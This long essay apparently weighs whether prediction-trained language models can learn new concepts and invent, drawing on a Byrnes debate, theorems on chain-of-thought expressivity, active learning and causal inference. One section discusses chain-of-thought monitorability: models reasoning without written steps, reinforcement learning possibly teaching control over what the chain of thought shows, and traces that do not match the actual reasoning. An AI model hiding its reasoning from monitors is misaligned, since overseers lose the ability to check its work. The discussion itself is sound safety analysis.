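Feedback matters as much as the number of options. If the searcher could tell after each step whether that step was right, it would need at most ten attempts at each of the eight steps, or 80 in total. If it finds out only at the end, it may have to try all 100 million sequences. Byrnes's video game lies between these cases, and so do most research problems. A chemist can find out early that an electrolyte is flammable, but may need a year to learn that it slowly corrodes the electrode.

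### What a thought is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of how to choose what to think about in 1991. They treated each piece of thinking as an action, with a cost and an expected benefit. The value of a computation c is roughly

value of c = E[ max over a of û(a | c) ] − max over a of û(a) − cost of c,

where û(a) is the reasoner's present estimate of how good option a is, and û(a | c) is its estimate after doing the computation.

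This closely resembles the value of information, but the reasoner's estimates change because it works out more of the consequences of what it already knows, without learning anything new about the outside world. The theory is for reasoners with limited computing power, since a reasoner with unlimited power would already have worked out everything and would gain nothing from more computation.

Suppose a chemist estimates that design A is worth 60 and design B is worth 50. An hour of calculation would move her estimate of B to either 80 or 20, with even odds. Half the time she would switch to B and get 80, and half the time she would stay with A and get 60, for an average of 70. If she values the hour at 4, the calculation has a net value of 6. She could instead spend the hour refining her estimate of A, which would move it to 55 or 65. She would still choose A either way, so she would lose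 4.

To choose her thoughts perfectly, the chemist would have to calculate the value of every possible calculation, which would itself take time. Russell and Wefald instead evaluated each computation separately, as if the reasoner had to act immediately after it. They used this shortcut to control search in a program that played the board game Othello.

The shortcut fails when thoughts are useful only in combination. Half of a proof may be useless by itself, so a reasoner that looks one step ahead will never start on it. This is Byrnes's problem of not knowing whether you are on the right track until you win. One remedy is to learn from many past problems which kinds of first step tend to help eventually, even when they bring no immediate benefit. Reinforcement learning is designed for this because it credits early actions for later rewards. The theory therefore supports Byrnes's 2021 claim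 more strongly than the video game does.

A predictor could also learn such habits from people's writing. In textbooks, forum threads and notebooks, people often write that an approach isn't working and try another. But most published proofs and papers leave out the dead ends, so much less is written about how people searched than about what they found. Habits that suit a human also may not suit a machine, since it can recall far more and checks its work differently.

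### How many steps fit in one pass

A language model can't do much trial and error in a single forward pass. Each layer can use only the results of the layers before it, so a model with 100 layers can do at most about 100 sequential steps, although each step can include many parallel calculations.

Suppose a company keeps a log in which each entry gives a battery's number and the number of its replacement. You want to know which battery now stands where number 12 originally stood. If the battery in that position has been replaced 1,000 times, following the replacements one by one takes 1,000 steps. A cleverer method first works out, for every battery, which one came two replacements later, then four, then eight, and so on. Ten rounds cover 1,024 replacements. But longer chains still need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

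William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal stated this limit formally in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). Suppose a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with at most a constant times log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input. Then any problem it can solve in one forward pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a power of n and a gate can take a majority vote of its inputs. Many complexity theorists have conjectured that following a long chain is a problem outside this class.

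A chain of thought lifts the limit because the model feeds each token it writes back into its first layer, so a result from layer 100 can influence layer 1 of the next pass. With 1,000 tokens, a 100-layer model can do up to 100,000 rounds in sequence.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how many tokens the model writes. If it writes t(n) intermediate tokens on an input of length n, then

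TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with t(n) tokens. The left side means they can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t(n) steps. The right side means they can't solve any problem that needs more memory than about t(n) + log n.

If the number of tokens grows only like log n, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as a lock that opens after the right sequence of keys. If it can grow like any power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

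The left side requires the number of tokens to grow no faster than a power of n. Its proof also assumes a slightly generalised way of rescaling numbers between layers, and a simplified form of attention that is split equally among all the positions with the highest score. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

Both results are about inputs that grow without limit, so they don't establish whether a particular 100-layer model can solve a particular problem. Neither result involves reward, and a base model can also write a chain of thought. The results therefore show that hard problems take many steps, but not that reward has to teach the model which steps to take.

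### The linear algebra textbook

In March 2026, Byrnes and his readers argued about whether writing things down is enough when the ideas are new, in the comments on his essay claiming that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning. He proposed a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all of linear algebra removed, along with everything that depends on it. The model is then given some linear algebra textbooks in its context, which is the text it can read while answering. He asked whether it could answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the subject further.

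Byrnes strongly predicted that the model couldn't learn linear algebra from the textbooks. The subject consists of connected concepts, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, and most sentences in a textbook explain one of them in terms of others. Such a sentence makes no sense to someone who knows none of them. The model has one forward pass to understand enough to write a useful first token. Its weights don't change, so on the next pass it faces the same incomprehensible text plus one token. However much it writes, he argued, it always reads the books and its notes as if for the first time.

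A human student's brain, by contrast, changes as she studies. After a few weeks with the books, she starts to understand sentences that once meant nothing to her. Her notes help her because her brain has changed too. If she could send them back to herself before she began, her past self would still need weeks to learn the subject. Byrnes thought that adding the notes Arthur Cayley wrote while inventing the matrix wouldn't help the model either.

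He said nobody had run this experiment, but he thought several observations fitted his prediction. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would make sense if models mostly use concepts already in their weights. Some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also do worse on unusual private codebases, where many unfamiliar parts depend on each other. But these observations have other explanations. More data would help even a model that could learn new concepts from its context, and a strange codebase is hard for a new human employee too. Models trained only on text from before a certain date come closer to a real test.

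One commenter thought the model might manage because it doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass. It can leave notes for itself, such as where to look first when a certain kind of bug appears. Byrnes answered that a model can in a trivial sense do anything this way, since it could follow the steps of a Turing machine without understanding them. He was asking about understanding, which he thought had to be in the weights.

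The commenter then argued that the difference between weights and context is smaller than it seems. When a transformer reads a token, it stores intermediate results from each layer and can use them when processing later tokens. These stored activations affect the next token much as changed weights would. If the model wrote a clear explanation of what a matrix is, the activations stored at the end might contain a rich representation of the concept that the model could then use.

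Byrnes pointed out that information can't pass from a later layer to an earlier one. For example, what layer 7 works out at the 12th token is unavailable to layer 4 at the 72nd. The commenter agreed, but said that the model could put what it had learned into words, such as a note that a matrix can be thought of as a linear transformation, which its early layers could then quickly absorb. Byrnes replied that this was probably in the textbooks already. He treated the books and the notes as one "extended textbook", and claimed that a model that had never seen any linear algebra couldn't come to understand eigenvectors from any textbook within a single forward pass.

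In his last main reply, the commenter arguing against Byrnes also relied partly on reward, saying it could teach the model to write better notes. Over many problems, the model could learn to make analogies suited to its own early layers, to write several explanations so that later passes have more to choose from, and to notice when it hasn't understood something and look elsewhere. He conceded that current models are bad at this, that training by prediction might not build the ability, and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to build it.

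They didn't reach agreement. The commenter accepted that the model would fail if no possible text could explain the subject in one pass. He still thought such a text was plausible for a model in the near future, though the exchange had made him a little less confident. He added that a model might automate AI research without learning anything as deep as linear algebra, since many improvements remain that need few new ideas. Another reader found Byrnes convincing, and said that squeezing years of human learning into about ten serial steps of forming concepts would be extremely inefficient.

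Byrnes is right that the notes are just more text, but his claim that no text could work is very strong. Good notes can explain a new idea in terms of ideas the model already has. For example, they can describe a matrix as a recipe for moving every point on a rubber sheet, and an eigenvector as an arrow that this movement stretches without turning. A model that understands rubber sheets may need only a few layers to understand that description. If each new concept took five layers and depended on the one before, a 100-layer model could build 20 new concepts in one pass. The figure of five is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but the example shows that the disagreement is about how many layers understanding takes.

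Changing the weights has an advantage here. A mathematician who has learned what an eigenvector is recognises the idea at once, without rebuilding it from pictures of arrows and rubber sheets, so she can use it as the first step towards something harder. A model that has to rebuild its new concepts on every pass has fewer layers left for using them, and this problem gets worse as the subject grows.

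Learning a language from a book is a milder version of the textbook test. Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar, a word list and example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. This result supports Byrnes's opponent less than it seems to. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) found that almost all the benefit of such a book came from its translated example sentences, and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models tested in that paper seem to have copied patterns more than they learned concepts.

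### Copying a learner

Other readers suggested algorithm distillation as evidence that a model with fixed weights can imitate a learner after all. In this line of research, researchers train a transformer on records of a reinforcement learning system getting better at a task. They hope the transformer will learn how to improve, and then keep improving at new tasks while its own weights stay fixed.

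Byrnes doubted that any of this research had shown a model learning how to learn. If you watch a friend take 20 attempts to beat a difficult opponent in a game, and then win on your second attempt, you have learned how to beat that opponent, but you haven't necessarily learned how to learn. As a better test, he proposed cutting off the records well before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the student goes on to find strategies that the teacher never showed it. A commenter had offered one paper's graph as an example of a student doing this, but agreed after some discussion that he had misread it.

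Another reader reported that he had trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to copy a standard method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on runs of 50 steps and continued learning up to the 100th. This shows that fixed weights can contain a simple learning rule, but keeping count of a few payouts is far easier than inventing linear algebra.

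One commenter pointed out that learning usually means making a correction, checking the result, and correcting again. A transformer with D layers can make only a number of such corrections proportional to D in one pass, however long its context is. The game-playing system in Byrnes's essay made a million updates, so a 100-layer model would fall short by a factor of about 10,000.

With a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, the same model could run a million sequential rounds, so the number of steps might no longer be the obstacle. But each new token passes very little information back to the first layer. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a single update to a neural network can change millions of weights. The model can also use its stored activations, but each layer can read only those produced at its own depth or shallower. Byrnes's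 opponent thought that models might manage with this narrow channel, and neither of them had a way to measure how much it would limit them.

Some researchers avoid the problem by letting the weights change while the model is in use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two such designs from Google. Titans adds a memory network that updates its own weights when an input is unexpected. The later design, Hope, has several parts that change at different speeds, so that the fast parts can pick up new information and the slower ones can keep it. In one experiment, models learned Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model learning through its context largely lost the first language after learning the second, while a model with three levels of changing weights did nearly as well as one that had learned a single language. The largest model trained from scratch with the Hope design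 had 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

The same post presents the argument that none of this may be necessary. Models with long contexts, good search tools and well-kept notes may do everything people need without changing their weights, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The post gives more reasons to doubt this, mainly that learning from context probably recombines representations the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones.

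Byrnes would accept systems like these as a different case if their weight updates were powerful enough. In his view, the learning would then come from the program that changes the weights, and a model couldn't have picked it up by imitation. He applies the same limit to models trained by reward if their weights are fixed afterwards. So this argument is about whether learning has to continue during the work, and a system trained purely by prediction could meet that requirement by updating its predictions as it goes.

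But such a system would still need a way to choose which experiences to update on. Titans uses surprise, which doesn't require the system to want anything. A memory that stored whatever was most surprising would fill with random noise, such as the coin tosses, unless training had also taught it what to forget.

### Reasoning that isn't written down

Models can now do much more in a single pass than GPT-3 could. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes models better at solving problems without a chain of thought, which is a safety concern because people often oversee AI systems by reading their chains of thought. The paper found that base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the architecture help too. Reinforcement learning could increase a different ability,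 that of controlling what appears in the chain of thought.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of its average loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's newest models. In natural logarithms, this means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens rose from about 0.37 to over 0.45. Pachocki links these seemingly small differences to large changes in ability.

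draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are closely linked. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written news item about that post, gives its estimate for an internal OpenAI model as tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50.

This supports the side that favours prediction. In 2021, Byrnes contrasted problems whose answers jump to mind with problems that have to be broken down. Better prediction has moved many problems from the second group to the first, and reward doesn't seem to be the main reason. If a model can do 25 minutes of human work in one pass, it may also be able to make sense of more new concepts that way than Byrnes expected. But those tasks presumably use concepts that were already in the training data. A person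 can do a lot in 25 minutes with familiar ideas, and Byrnes never denied that models could do the same.

Changes in architecture raise the limit more directly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Raschka (2026) explains the design in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. If a model runs 40 of its 60 layers four times, it gets 180 rounds in sequence instead of 60. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent OpenAI change as letting models think for longer before each token of the chain of thought. In the spring, a reader of Byrnes's essay had asked about a related design, in which the first layer could use what the last layer had computed for the previous token. He imagined an optimist saying that the weights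 would then only have to contain a method of learning, while the understanding would happen in the activations. A fixed number of loops doesn't make this possible, because the model still starts again from the first layer at each token.

The chain of thought may also be a poor record of the steps a model takes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that on grade-school mathematics, models often reach correct answers through invalid written steps, and that this happens more on harder problems. So we can't always tell from the text whether, or how much, the model searched.

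Pachocki thinks a model gets nearly all of its ability from learning to predict, and that prompting and reinforcement learning mostly bring that ability out. He says GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought productively, and that this led OpenAI to train models specifically to reason this way. If so, a model trained to predict had already learned some of the habits for breaking down problems that Byrnes thought would require reward.

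In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity in the same figures, although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. This favours Byrnes, because those models had learned from reward which lines of thought tend to succeed. Pachocki could still say that the reward was bringing out abilities that GPT-4 already had. Experiments that compare models before and after such training are a better way to find out.

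Perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki said groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. Better prediction seems to have made the difference, but in systems that had already learned to search.

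## Theorems about given data and chosen data

Byrnes and Ruthenis argue mostly from examples. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about narrower versions of their question, which specify what a learner receives and what it may choose. In some of these versions, a learner that chooses its data does far better than one that is given its data, but in others it gains almost nothing by choosing.

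### Finding a threshold

Suppose an additive prevents battery fires above some concentration and does nothing below it. The concentration can be anything from 0 to 1, and a laboratory wants to find the threshold to within 1/1,000.

A passive learner receives test results at random concentrations. If it guesses that the threshold is the lowest concentration that worked, it will be off by more than 1/1,000 only if no test fell within 1/1,000 above the threshold. The chance of this is 0.999ᵐ after m tests, which is 37% after 1,000 tests and 5% after 3,000. So it needs on the order of 1,000 tests, or in general on the order of 1/ε tests for an error of ε.

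An active learner can test 0.5 first. If the additive works there, the threshold is lower, so the learner tests 0.25 next. Otherwise it tests 0.75. Each test halves the range, so ten tests reduce it to 1/1,024. The number of tests grows like log₂(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that this method needs about 20 labels where random sampling would need a million.

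In this example, the whole gain comes from better data. A passive learner that received the same ten results would know the threshold just as well. But nobody could have chosen those ten tests in advance without knowing the threshold, because each test depends on the result of the one before. Someone who knew the threshold could show where it is with two tests, one just below it and one just above.

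Choosing what to test can also make a learner worse. In an example adapted from Dasgupta, 45% of batteries have very little additive and burn, and 45% have a lot and are safe. Two small groups lie in between, each with 5% of the batteries. All the batteries in the lower small group are safe, but half of those in the upper one burn, so no threshold for a safe amount of additive fits perfectly. The best threshold lies below both small groups and is wrong about 2.5% of batteries. If a learner's first few random tests all come from the two large groups, it may place its threshold inside the upper small group. If it then always tests the battery closest to its current threshold, it will never test the lower small group. It will settle on a threshold that is wrong about 5% of batteries, however many tests it does.

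A more cautious method, from Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, skips a test only if every rule that fits the results so far predicts the same outcome. The method assumes that some rule fits perfectly, but later researchers extended it to cases like this one. Dasgupta shows that on a wide range of problems, the number of labels it needs also grows only like log(1/ε). This theorem requires much less of a chooser than Byrnes does, because the method only has to rule out redundant tests, not find the most informative one or rank subjects by value.

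### When choosing gains little

Now suppose the additive works only within a band of concentrations that covers 1/1,000 of the range. There are 1,000 separate places the band could be, and a failed test rules out only one of them. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* proved that no way of choosing tests avoids this. A learner has to test about half the places to have an even chance of finding the band. Once a test succeeds, the learner can find both edges by repeated halving. If the band covered a fifth of the range, about five random tests would find it and about 20 more would locate its edges.

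Many inventions are more like the narrow band than the threshold. Most candidate battery electrolytes fail, for example, and one failure may reveal little about the others. Another kind of data can help. In one of Dasgupta's examples, the data lie on a circle and the hidden boundary cuts off only a tiny slice, which is hard to find. But the learner also has a few points from a second circle, which the same boundary cuts in half. It can locate the boundary by halving on the second circle, then use that to find the slice on the first. A chemist does something similar when she measures how well each electrolyte conducts, which varies gradually, before building complete batteries that would nearly all fail. In Dasgupta's example, however, points from the second circle may be so rare that the learner has to search an enormous collection to find any.

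Noise also reduces the gain from choosing data. Suppose the best available rule is wrong a fraction ν of the time, and the learner wants to come within ε of that rule's error rate. A passive learner needs roughly dν/ε² labels, where d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. On some problems, every active learner needs roughly dν²/ε². If ν is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the passive learner needs about 1,000d labels and the active learner about 100d, so choosing data reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of about ten on these problems.

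For about two decades, researchers didn't know whether every set of rules allows such a saving when there is noise. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that it does. For data without noise, Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, had already shown how to turn any passive method into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, except on trivial problems. The narrow band is consistent with the 2012 result because the saving there does begin, but only when the learner wants an error smaller than the band's width.

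### Learning a hidden machine

In the threshold problem, a passive learner can catch up by collecting more data. In other problems, it may have all the data it needs and still be unable to find the pattern in a reasonable time.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string of symbols one at a time, changes state after each, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. For example, a lamp with one button could be lit at the start and after every third press, and dark otherwise. The string is the series of presses, and the machine accepts it if the lamp is lit at the end.

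*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives a method for learning any such machine. The learner may ask whether the machine accepts a particular string. It may also propose a complete machine, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which it fails.

The learner keeps a table. Each row is a series of presses, and each column is a series of further presses used as a test. The learner treats two rows with the same results as the same state until a test gives different results for them. It first finds that the lamp is lit after no presses and dark after one or two. One press and two presses look the same, so the learner proposes a machine with two states, in which the lamp goes dark and stays dark. The teacher answers that the lamp is lit after three presses.

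The learner adds this to its table and notices a conflict. After one press or two the lamp is dark, but one more press lights it only in the second case. These must therefore be different states, and the learner adds "one more press" as a new column:

| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lit | Dark |
| 1 | Dark | Dark |
| 2 | Dark | Lit |
| 3 | Lit | Dark |

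The row for three presses is the same as the row for none, so the machine has three states and cycles through them. In general, the number of questions grows no faster than a power of the number of states and the length of the teacher's counterexamples. Instead of having a teacher check the whole machine it proposes, the learner can test the proposal on random strings. If the proposal gives the right answer on enough of them, it is probably accurate.

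Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that random examples alone are probably not enough. They compared a learner to an eavesdropper who wants to read other people's encrypted messages. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message, so the eavesdropper can make as many examples of correct decryption as she likes by encrypting messages herself. If she could learn the decryption rule efficiently from these examples, the system would be insecure.

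But that rule is simple for someone who has the secret key. Kearns and Valiant showed how to build problems of this kind into finite automata of moderate size. A method that could efficiently learn all such automata from random examples, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing, could break the RSA encryption system and factor certain large numbers. Their theorem therefore depends on the assumption that no efficient method can do these things. Breaking keys of one length wouldn't refute the assumption, because it concerns how fast the work grows as keys get longer.

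Together with Angluin's method, the theorem shows that asking questions can make an infeasible learning problem feasible. But the theorem covers the worst case. A passive learner may do well on most of the patterns it encounters, because patterns such as those in battery chemistry were not designed to hide their rules.

Asking questions also stops helping when the machines are slightly more complicated. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, proved under similar assumptions that no learner can efficiently learn general logical formulas, even if it can ask about any input. The same is true of combinations of several automata, such as a machine that accepts a string only if every one of the automata accepts it.

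### Seeing and setting

Records of ordinary use can leave a question about cause unanswered, even when there are only two variables. Suppose a company records whether each of its cells runs hot (X = 1) and whether its internal resistance is high (Y = 1). It finds that 45% of the cells are hot with high resistance, 45% are cool with low resistance, 5% are hot with low resistance, and 5% are cool with high resistance.

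Heat may damage the cells and raise their resistance. In that case, X behaves like a fair coin toss and Y copies it with probability 0.9. Or high resistance may make the cells run hot, since a current passing through a resistance produces heat. Then Y is the coin toss and X copies it with probability 0.9. Both explanations give the same four percentages. A model trained to predict these records would reach an average loss of about 1.02 per cell whichever explanation was true, so training would not favor either explanation.

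Suppose the company deliberately heats some cells, which sets X to 1. If heat raises resistance, Y will be 1 with probability 0.9. If resistance causes the heat, warming a cell from outside won't change its resistance, and Y will be 1 with probability 0.5. If nine out of ten heated cells had high resistance, that would favour the first explanation by about 40 to 1. Heavy use might also cause both the heat and the resistance, in which case the probability would again be 0.5. To tell this apart from resistance causing the heat, the company would have to raise the resistance of some cells and see whether they got hotter.

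Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a general version of this. They describe a system by a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from some of the others and from outside random influences. Such a model answers questions at three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl called seeing, doing and imagining:

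- Seeing: how likely is Y = 1 among cells that happen to be hot? This is P(Y = 1 | X = 1).
- Doing: how likely would Y = 1 be if we heated a cell? This is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).
- Imagining: this cell was hot and its resistance is high, so would its resistance be low if it had stayed cool?

The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the levels of observation and intervention, since every model has another that produces the same observations but different effects of intervention. Better hardware doesn't help to choose between the two models, because both fit the observations equally well.

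Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented example of misleading observations. Among patients who took a drug, 74% survived, against 32% of those who didn't. But if every patient took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Doctors had mostly given the drug to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with natural resistance to the disease developed. The drug helped those patients and harmed everyone else.

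The opposite can happen too. In another of their examples, treatment and recovery look unrelated, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. A quarter of the patients would recover only if treated, but none of them is treated. Another quarter are also untreated but recover anyway, so half of the untreated patients recover, the same share as among the treated.

The theorem still allows us to learn about causes from observation, but only if we add assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those for studying associations. One common assumption is that effects don't cancel each other out exactly. Suppose manufacturing faults are unrelated to hot weather among all batteries, but among failed batteries, those without a fault have usually been through hot weather. If the records include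 every relevant variable, this pattern suggests that faults and heat each cause failures. Timing helps too. If the cells got hot months before their resistance rose, the rise can't have caused the heat, although heavy use could still have caused both.

### An ideal passive predictor

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a passive learner with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could be generating its data, gives each program of length K bits an initial weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, and predicts by taking the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Programs that predict badly lose weight as more data arrive.

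Solomonoff proved that this predictor learns any pattern a computer can produce. Suppose the true source of the data is a program of K bits. The average then always gives the data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true program gives them, because the true program is part of the average with that weight. Since loss is −log p,

total loss of the predictor − total loss of the true program ≤ K·ln 2.

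This holds however long the data continue. If K is 1,000, the predictor's extra loss can never exceed 693 in total, which is less than 0.0007 per prediction over a million predictions. Byrnes had this kind of ideal predictor in mind when he granted that prediction could work in principle. No real computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish.

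This predictor does not face the difficulty that Kearns and Valiant found. A secret key is short, so the program that decrypts messages has a substantial weight and soon dominates the average. Eve had enough data but too little computing time.

But unlimited computing doesn't supply missing data. With 100 random tests of the additive, the predictor still can't determine where the threshold lies between the nearest results on either side of it. For the hot cells, consider a program in which heat raises resistance and one in which resistance causes heat. Each record is equally probable under both, so the data never change their relative weights. The predictor would forecast the company's records as well as anyone could, but it could never learn from watching more cells what heating one would do.

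### What a reader can inherit

The causal hierarchy theorem is about what kind of information a learner needs, which somebody else can collect. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to decide which cells to heat, and records the results. The share of heated cells with high resistance then measures the effect of heating. A model that learned only to predict these records would learn whether the probability of high resistance after heating is 0.9 or 0.5.

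Text is full of records of interventions. Scientific papers report experiments, repair manuals describe what happens when someone replaces a part, and programmers write on forums that changing one line fixed a bug. A model that trains on these records learns from other people's interventions without making any itself. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that passively trained models can also learn strategies for running their own experiments.

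Text can also state a conclusion outright. A reader told that "the additive works above 0.37" doesn't need the ten chosen tests or 1,000 random ones it would take to find that threshold. Applying the theorems about random labels to a passive reader therefore greatly overstates its disadvantage, because people wrote most of what it reads after finding the answer. This favours Ruthenis's position on any question that people have already investigated.

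But a reader has to work out which records describe real interventions. Without more context, "Doctors gave the drug to 200 patients" could describe a randomised trial, in which the comparison with other patients shows what the drug does, or ordinary treatment, as in the example where survival rates made a harmful drug look helpful.

The harder problem for invention is that nobody has yet done the experiments that matter most. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that this is less of an obstacle where people know the underlying mechanisms, as they often do in molecular biology and Newtonian physics. Someone with a complete model of the mechanisms can compute the effect of an intervention without trying it. A model that learned enough physics and chemistry from old experiments might predict what a new electrolyte would do. That is more or less what Ruthenis hopes for, and the theorem doesn't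 rule it out. But if the answer depends on an unmeasured reaction at the electrode's surface, known theory may not determine it.

### Why capable agents contain world-models

Other theorems relate agents directly to world-models. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can keep making good decisions when conditions change. In the drug example, a doctor who goes by the survival rates may do well while her colleagues prescribe as usual, but she will do badly when their prescribing changes unless she knows who benefits from the drug and why.

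*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; also circulated as *General Agents Need World Models*) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals. The proof includes a method for extracting the world-model from the agent's choices.

A questioner can estimate how often a robot's unreliable pump starts by giving the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then have the pump start at most 80 times in the next 100 attempts, or turn right and then have the pump start more than 80 times. A robot that reliably achieves its goals will turn whichever way gives it the better chance. The questioner repeats this with other numbers in place of 80. If the robot turns right for every number up to about 90 and left above that, the pump probably starts about 90% of the time. By asking similar questions about every action in every situation,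 the questioner can build a complete table of what leads to what, without looking inside the robot.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be the estimate that the questioner extracts. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. The agent's failure rate is δ, which means that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is 0.9, δ is 0.1 and n is 201, the error is at most about 0.03. To halve that, the agent has to handle goals about four times as long.

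The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. It allows the agent to be ignorant of rare events, since the error can be large relative to a small P. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract a useful model from such an agent's choices. The agent only needs to know which action is better, so it behaves identically whether its two options' chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5.

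*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully observe. It also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two ways to succeed, are enough. For agents that act partly at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between turning left and right could achieve at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing about the pump.

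Cifuentes admits that the result for hidden worlds is odd, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals are about the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has. After its first choice, it can do this by moving at random for as long as it takes. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve the goals quickly.

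These theorems show that a sufficiently capable agent contains a world-model. Byrnes claims the converse, that a sufficiently good world-model requires an agent, so the theorems don't support him. The table that the questioner extracts from the robot is itself a world-model, and it doesn't want or choose anything. The theorems also apply to any capable agent however it was trained, including one that learned everything from a library, so they can't show that an agent has to choose its own training data.

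Here too, "contain" means only that a questioner can recover the model from the agent's behaviour. The agent may have no separate part that does the predicting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly. If the predictions are spread through everything the agent does, Ruthenis can't remove the part that decides and keep the rest. He could in principle use the extraction method to get a model without an agent, but he would need a capable agent first.

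The causal hierarchy theorem is the nearest thing to the theorem Byrnes needs. It implies that an accurate model of what actions do requires either data from interventions or assumptions that make up for the lack of such data. But the theorem allows the data and the assumptions to come from other people.

### From labels to concepts

In nearly all these theorems, someone has fixed the possible answers in advance. Kearns and Valiant define a concept as an unknown set of examples from a known class of such sets. Bareinboim and colleagues start from a given list of variables. In the threshold problem, someone has already worked out that the concentration of the additive is what matters. Suppose fires depend instead on the ratio of the additive to the salt in the electrolyte. If the amount of salt varies between batteries, no threshold for the additive alone fits the data, and halving the range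 leads to a wrong answer. Ten tests are enough once someone thinks of the ratio. The theorem measures the benefit of choosing those tests, but it doesn't cover how to come up with the ratio.

Angluin's method comes somewhat closer to forming a concept. Without being told that the lamp counts presses in threes, the learner discovers that one press and two presses leave it in different states, although it looks the same, by finding a test that separates them. Scientists have sometimes discovered hidden properties in a similar way. But the method assumes from the start that the answer is a finite automaton, and the learner only adds states to that automaton. It never invents a new kind of description.

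Solomonoff's predictor has no such restriction, because it includes every program. Its list already contains any concept that a computer can express, including the matrix and whatever people will invent next. This is the purest version of the view that a world-model already contains the ideas for new inventions, but "contains" can mean very little, since the list contains the matrix before the predictor has seen any data.

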